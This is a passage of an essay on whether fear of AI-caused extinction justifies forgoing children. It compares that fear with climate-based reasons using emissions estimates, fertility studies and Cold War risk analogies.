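In *What Are Children For?* (2024), Anastasia Berg and Rachel Wiseman argue that anyone deciding whether to have children has to take a view on whether human life is worth living despite its suffering. They don't think everybody should have children. But someone who says the future is too frightening for a child is making a judgement about human life that is hard to limit to their own family.

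Marianne Durano (2026), a French philosopher, took a much blunter view in the Catholic outlet Aleteia shortly after Coxon's resignation. She thinks humanity's extinction has already begun, because people have stopped having children, and robots will replace the children they don't have. She sees AI as a symptom of a humanity that no longer tries to build a future its children would want.

This is an exaggeration, since people still have well over a hundred million babies a year, but it has some force as a warning about what would happen if everyone reasoned like the most frightened forum members. If nobody had a child for about fifty years, humanity would die out even if AI did no harm, and the last few decades would resemble the childless world of *The Children of Men*. One of Wise's readers, who was thinking about having another child, made the same point more gently, saying that somebody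 has to have children if people want humanity to prosper alongside AI one day.

But no particular couple has to have children for humanity to continue. If a few thousand worried people have none, the population will hardly change. If everybody waited three years to see what superintelligence did, there would be a few unusually small school classes, but humanity would carry on. Deciding not to have a child is giving up on humanity only if the reason is that the human future isn't worth having. Krueger doesn't seem to think this, since he has tried to protect that future.

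Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, helps to explain why people without children can also find meaning in humanity's future. He thinks this meaning comes from being attached to that future, not from contributing to it. A childless aunt or a teacher can be as attached to it as any parent.

Having children doesn't prove much attachment either. Durano herself complains that technology billionaires warn of the apocalypse while having huge numbers of children. She mentions Elon Musk, who has at least 14, and Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, who boasts of about a hundred through sperm donation. She suspects they dream of a future for their own descendants and not for everyone else's.

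## How does the case compare with not having children because of climate change?

Well before AI frightened the general public, many people were asking whether climate change was a reason not to have children. In early 2019, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told her Instagram followers that scientists expect children's lives to be very difficult, and asked whether it was still OK to have children. Because this debate is older, researchers have had time to check whether people who worry about climate change have fewer children, which nobody has yet done for AI.

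People who decide against having children because of climate change usually argue either that a child will add to emissions and so make things worse for everyone else, or that the child will suffer in a warmer world. Only the worry about the child's suffering has a close counterpart in the case of AI.

### What one more birth adds

The best-known estimate of the emissions from having a child comes from Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas, who calculated in 2017 that having one fewer child cuts the emissions of a person in a rich country by an average of 58.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than 24 times as much as living without a car. Meehan Crist, in the London Review of Books (2020), describes the newspaper charts that followed, in which the bar for a baby was far taller than those for a cow, a plane and a car.

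The figure of 58.6 tonnes a year includes emissions from later generations, so it is not what one child emits annually. The method assigns a parent half of each child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's and so on down the generations, then divides the total by the number of years the parent can expect to live.

The main criticism is that this counts the same emissions many times. Suppose a woman born in 2100 emits one tonne. The method assigns half a tonne to each of her two parents, a quarter to each of her four grandparents and an eighth to each of her eight great-grandparents. Each of those generations is assigned one tonne in total, and she is responsible for it too, so one tonne is counted as four. Crist points out that a couple could use the same logic to blame their own parents for everything.

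The blogger Scott Alexander makes further objections in *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* (2021). The method assumes that people's emissions will never fall, although they have been falling in rich countries. He estimates that a child will emit about one tonne a year for 20 years at home and five tonnes a year for 70 years as an adult:

20 × 1 + 70 × 5 = 370 tonnes

By comparison, 58.6 tonnes a year for 80 years comes to about 4,700 tonnes. Alexander's figure may be low. The average American adult emits about 15 tonnes a year. Alexander expects that to halve by the time the child is in their 20s, and reaches five tonnes by assuming that the child will probably live in a city. But even at 15 tonnes a year throughout adulthood, the total would be only 1,070 tonnes. He thinks parents could pay about $30,000 to have machines remove their child's emissions from the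 air, though this assumes that the price will drop from $1,000 a tonne to about $50.

Jeff Kaufman objects in *Kids and Global Warming* (2017) that the estimate ignores everything a person does apart from emitting greenhouse gases. Nicholas herself still thinks people who really want children should have them. She told an interviewer that population is irrelevant to solving the climate crisis, because the world has only a few years to cut emissions and new people arrive too slowly to make much difference.

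Nicholas's point about timing also counts against one of Alexander's arguments. He thinks that if climate-conscious Americans stop having children, fewer people will vote for climate policies, since children tend to share their parents' politics. By his calculation, if 5% of the previous generation had chosen not to have children because of climate change, Donald Trump would have won the 2020 election. But a child born in 2021 can't vote until 2039, long after the decade Nicholas cares about.

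The argument from carbon footprints doesn't carry over to AI, because one more baby won't make superintelligence arrive sooner or make it more dangerous. The closest equivalent is the AI safety work that a parent might otherwise have done, and very few people do such work. So a couple who forgo a child because of AI usually can't claim to be sparing other people some harm, as a couple who do so because of climate change can. Their argument has to rest on the child's interests or their own.

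The two climate arguments also conflict. As Alexander notes, the huge carbon estimates assume that the family will keep having children far into the future. If the climate collapses in 2050, most of those descendants will never exist to emit anything. It therefore makes little sense for a couple to give full weight to both a large carbon legacy and the end of civilisation.

### A worse life or a shorter one

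Alexander also rejects the argument that the child will suffer. He says the scientific consensus is that climate change will be very bad but won't end civilisation. When he wrote, about 25–30% of the warming likely by 2100 had already happened, and most people in rich countries had barely noticed. He expects future warming to kill perhaps millions of people and cause tens of trillions of dollars in damage, but he thinks most of the victims won't be people like his readers' children.

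Crist is much gloomier than Alexander. She writes that the planet may already have passed tipping points that scientists don't yet understand, and that many people already live in conditions that amount to the end of the world. But they agree that climate change harms some people far more than others. Alexander is reassuring well-off Americans, and his argument would mean little to a subsistence farmer whose crops keep failing.

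The table compares this danger with extinction from AI.

| | Climate change | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm comes | Gradually, through heat, storms, drought and lost income | Probably suddenly, perhaps after an ordinary childhood |
| Who suffers | Mainly poor people in vulnerable places | Everyone |
| When | Already, and increasingly over many decades | Possibly within years, but nobody knows |
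| What experts think | Broad consensus that it is serious but won't kill everyone | Estimates from almost zero to 99% |
| Effect of one more birth on the threat | A small increase in emissions | Practically none |
| Chance of a far better future | None from warming itself | Some, if AI goes well |

For the child, the most important difference is how the harm would arrive. A child born into a warmer world will probably grow old in it, so the parents have to ask whether hardship could make that long life not worth living. It is hard to see how it could for nearly any child in a rich country. With AI, the child might have an excellent life but die young.

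A person can therefore accept one argument and reject the other. Someone who agrees with Julia Wise that ten happy years are worth having, but dreads decades of hardship for a child, has more reason to worry about the climate than about AI. The reverse is true for someone who thinks parents owe a child a decent chance of growing up.

Parents can also do more to protect a child from climate change than from a superintelligence that kills everyone, which no family can escape by moving. Alexander advises people in very low-lying cities such as Miami and Venice to consider moving rather than give up on having children.

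Some fears about climate change are easier to check than fears about AI. Someone who fears that the Earth will turn into Venus can read the UN climate panel's conclusion that human activity has virtually no chance of causing this. Someone with a 50% p(doom) can't look up the answer in the same way. That makes it harder to show that they are wrong, but they also have much less evidence to support a decision they may regret for the rest of their life.

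Waiting to have children makes more sense as a response to AI risk than to climate change, at least for a couple who are young enough. If the short AI timelines are right, they could learn a great deal about that risk in three years, whereas they would learn little about the world of 2080 from three more years of slow warming.

AI probably makes a child's prospects more uncertain in both directions than climate change does. AI might cure ageing, and climate change has no comparable benefit, but AI might also produce futures worse than death. The last row of the table therefore doesn't clearly favour having a child in the case of AI.

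### What worried people say

The figures that appear most often in this debate come from people who were already worried about climate change. Schneider-Mayerson and Leong (2020), in *Eco-reproductive concerns in the age of climate change*, surveyed 607 Americans aged 27 to 45. Of these committed environmentalists, 59.8% reported being very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint of having a child, and 96.5% about how their actual or imagined children would fare in a changed climate.

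Ten well-known climate activists, thinkers and organisations posted the survey link on social media, and respondents then passed it on, so the sample was not random. To take part, people had to be alarmed about global warming and already connecting it to their choices about children. Nearly three quarters were women, and 70% called themselves very liberal. The researchers didn't ask the 35% who had firmly ruled out children to rate their concern, because many had decided years earlier and might not remember how they had felt. The survey is good evidence of how people reason once climate change has become part of the decision, but not of how many people reason this way.

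Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024) surveyed a much larger group, 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25, for *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 52.3% said they were hesitant to have children and 62.9% agreed that "humanity is doomed".

People signed up for this survey without knowing its topic, which is a big improvement on recruiting through activists, and the researchers weighted the answers by age, sex and race. But they used commercial online panels, so the sample still wasn't representative, and the campaigning group Avaaz paid for the work. The researchers also counted mild answers, such as "somewhat agree", as agreement, so the 52.3% probably includes many people with only slight doubts. Some respondents were 16 and years away from deciding whether to have children.

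The statement that humanity is doomed had no date and didn't define doom, so the 62.9% who agreed with it shouldn't be read as a p(doom). In the same survey, 72.8% said they were likely to vote for candidates with aggressive climate policies, which suggests that many of those who called humanity doomed still thought the future was worth voting about. Many people who agree in polls that AI threatens humanity are probably speaking just as loosely.

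### What worried people do

Researchers can test whether worry changes behaviour only by asking people about it and then waiting to see who has a child. In *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?*, Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood (2024) scored 1,972 childless people in Britain on habits such as switching off lights and taking fewer flights, then checked six years later who had become a parent.

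About 24% of the people in the sample went on to have a child. The estimate was 19% for someone two standard deviations greener than average and 29% for someone two standard deviations less green, but only 58 people in the sample were that far from the average in either direction. Opinions about climate change, including whether a major environmental disaster was coming soon, did not reliably predict who would have a child.

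Six years is too short to tell whether the more environmentally minded people had decided against children or were having them later. *Do Environmentalists Forgo Parenthood?* followed about 20,000 people in the same British survey from 2009 to 2022. The gap in parenthood between the most and least environmentally minded widened between the ages of 25 and 35, then narrowed again by 42, so the most environmentally minded seem more likely to have delayed having children than to have decided against it.

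*Too worried about the environment to have children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025) uses a German survey that has measured people's concern about protecting the environment every year since 1984. Those who were very concerned between the ages of 16 and 23 were about as likely as others to be parents by 40.

The exception was people born in the late 1960s, among whom those with major concerns became parents at a rate 23% lower than their less worried peers. They had grown up amid fears that acid rain was killing Germany's forests, and they were in their teens or just out of them when the Chernobyl disaster happened. A generation that grows up with one vivid fear might respond to it more strongly than the averages suggest. But this is one result among several, and the study can't show that the fear caused the difference.

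In North America, the evidence that climate worry reduces births is even weaker. LoPalo (2025), in *Is Climate Anxiety a Driver of Fertility Decline?*, found that large climate-linked disasters only briefly changed how many children Americans considered ideal, and only in certain groups, such as Democrats and the college-educated. LoPalo also found that births had not fallen more in the places most exposed to climate change. *Climate and the Crib*, a report from the Canadian Christian think tank Cardus, found that women who worried about the climate wanted smaller families, but that their worry had no significant effect on births. Most of the difference in desired family size came from the women's politics.

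These studies could be missing a recent change. According to Population Europe, a network of research institutes, people who are very concerned about the climate are more likely to want no children in Finland and Estonia and, to a lesser extent, in Sweden. People who plan to remain childless tend to do so. If young people with such plans follow through, the effect on births won't be clear for another ten or fifteen years.

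A more general pessimism seems to matter more. Ivanova and Balbo (2024), in *Societal Pessimism and the Transition to Parenthood*, asked 1,807 childless people in the Netherlands how the next generation's lives would compare with life today. They then estimated the chance that a typical woman with a partner would have her first child in a given year:

| She expects the next generation's lives to be | Chance of a first child that year |
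|---|---|
| Much better than today | 15% |
| The same as today | 9% |
| Much worse than today | 6% |

If these yearly chances stay the same for five years, a woman who expects no change has a 38% chance of becoming a mother in that time (1 − 0.91⁵), and one who expects things to get much worse has a 27% chance (1 − 0.94⁵). The main measure left out air and water quality, so the difference wasn't just due to worry about the climate. Pessimism about any one of jobs, money or relationships was associated with fewer births.

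The University of Padua's *Few children?* (2026) reports an experiment with similar results. More than 8,000 people in Italy, Germany, the United States and Argentina compared pairs of imaginary situations and chose the one in which a couple would have a child. Income and stable housing strongly affected their choices, as did the outlook for the climate, the economy, democracy and peace. However, these choices had no consequences for the participants' own lives, and climate surveys show that such answers can differ greatly from what people go on to do.

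For AI, this suggests that the number of people who say they are frightened will be a poor guide to how many forgo children. The British results give more reason to believe people who have already changed their lives because of the risk, for example by leaving a career to campaign about it. Many of the others may have children later, although a delay can become permanent. If AI does reduce births, fear for jobs and incomes may well be a bigger cause than fear of extinction, since the Dutch study found a link with both.

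But the comparison has limits. A German who is very concerned about the environment may be thinking about rivers and woodland, and probably doesn't expect her child to die before starting school. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% within twenty years has a far stronger reason to change plans. A general survey would include too few such people to support any conclusion about them.

### Are we glad that our parents took the risk?

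Alexander allows that the scientific consensus could be wrong, and supposes a 1% chance that warming destroys the world. He can't say directly whether it is fair to bring a child into such a world, but he notes that our parents faced a similar question. The world has been at some risk of nuclear destruction ever since the Second World War, at times probably much higher than 1%, and our parents had us anyway. He is grateful that they did, and concludes that having children in a world with a 1% risk of apocalypse is fine.

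Only survivors can be grateful today. If there had been a nuclear war in 1962, the children it killed could not give their opinion. Survivors would be just as grateful if the risk had been 90%, so their gratitude can't show how much risk was acceptable. If a father bets the family's savings on a horse, wins, and uses the money to send his daughter to university, the bet was still reckless, even if she is delighted that he made it.

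One way to repair the argument is to drop the requirement that the child survives. A ten-year-old in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, had already had ten years of life and could have been glad of them whether or not war followed. This version covers those who would have died as well as those who lived. But it depends on Wise's claim that a short, happy life is worth having, and the Cold War example can't substitute for that claim. If the claim is true, it hardly matters whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

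How people would die also matters. Many victims of a nuclear war would have died slowly from burns, radiation or hunger. If AI killed everyone quickly, a child born now might suffer less than a child born in 1962 would have suffered in a nuclear war.

A better way to repair the argument is to ask whether we would blame our parents for having us, given what they knew. Most of us wouldn't, and that judgement doesn't depend on how things turned out. The argument can then support having children when the risks are about as large as those our parents faced.

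How big were those risks? A 1% chance of nuclear war each year for the 45 years or so of the Cold War would have added up to

1 − 0.99⁴⁵ = 36%

President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the missile crisis alone at between one in three and even. Such estimates are guesses, as are those about AI, and a child's risk of death was lower than the risk of war because many people would have survived. But parents in the 1950s may well have been exposing a child to a 10% chance of dying in a nuclear war. If they did nothing wrong by having children, a 10% risk from AI doesn't make it wrong to have children today.

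The Cold War precedent is much weaker for a risk of 50%. For a child who would otherwise live to 80, a 1% chance of extinction within ten years reduces life expectancy by about nine months, while a 50% chance within twenty years reduces it by about 35 years. Even if the smaller loss is acceptable, it doesn't follow that the larger one is. Few parents in the Cold War thought their baby was as likely as not to die before the age of twenty, so we can't infer from their example what someone who does think so should do. A defence of having children at that level of risk has to rely on the older comparison with the centuries when about half of all children died before adulthood, or on Wise's claim about short lives.

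### Is it only distress?

Some people think neither decision is about the child. In the forum debate about short timelines, the parent of a toddler wrote that reluctance to have children because of AI looked exactly like reluctance because of climate change. In this parent's view, both are emotional reactions to a world that seems scary and out of control, and neither makes sense as a judgment about what would be good for the child. The parent also warned that people in online communities can frighten one another until they all feel the way everyone else seems to feel. Asparouhova also groups the two movements together, but she blames a lost sense of agency.

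A harsher version of the charge is that the stated fear is an excuse. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) covered responses to Alexander's essay, including one from a reader who called climate change "a neat excuse" for avoiding the responsibilities of parenthood. Others immediately replied that they had been seriously considering having no children because of the climate, and that the essay had made them think again. Their replies suggest that the fear was sincere, since people don't usually give up an excuse so easily when they hear a counterargument.

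Still, some people attribute to climate change a decision they had already made for other reasons. Schneider-Mayerson and Leong excluded 30 such responses, and they set an upper age limit because respondents in their fifties and sixties did this so often. In twenty years, some childless people will probably remember AI as having mattered more to their decision than it did.

People who are distressed about climate change may have good reason to be. Lewandowski and colleagues write that researchers generally regard painful feelings about climate change as normal and not necessarily a sign of a mental health problem. Jade Sasser, an environmental scientist quoted in The Daily Climate's *Having children in a climate-conscious world*, also calls climate anxiety a normal response and says the way to deal with it is to solve climate change. In the Dutch study, people who were pessimistic about the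 next generation were only slightly more likely to be depressed, and the link between pessimism and fewer births remained after the researchers controlled for depression.

Fear doesn't show that a person is reasoning badly. A father who snatches his daughter back from a busy road is frightened and also acting in her interests. A more useful test is whether the fear rises and falls with the danger to the child.

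People who decide against having children because of climate change are often not the ones whose children would face the most danger. Alexander observes that the people in news stories about forgoing children are mostly well-off, educated Americans, whose children would be among the safest and most comfortable in history. LoPalo's results fit this, since reactions to disasters depended on politics and education, and births did not fall more in the places where children face the greatest danger. This suggests that many people base the decision more on how they feel about the state of the world than on what they expect to happen to their own child.

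This test is harder to apply to AI, because extinction would threaten every child equally. We can instead ask whether people change their plans when their forecast changes. The parent who gave up on a second child as the expected date of advanced AI drew closer seems to have done so. Someone who still wouldn't have a child if their estimate of the risk fell from 50% to 1% probably has another reason, even if they aren't aware of it.

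Nobody has a duty to create a child, and a person who would spend years terrified for one can reasonably decline for their own sake. But it helps to distinguish this reason from worry about the child's chances. A better forecast might change the mind of someone with that worry, while someone who is mainly distressed may learn more from spending a few months away from AI news and then asking again whether they want a baby.
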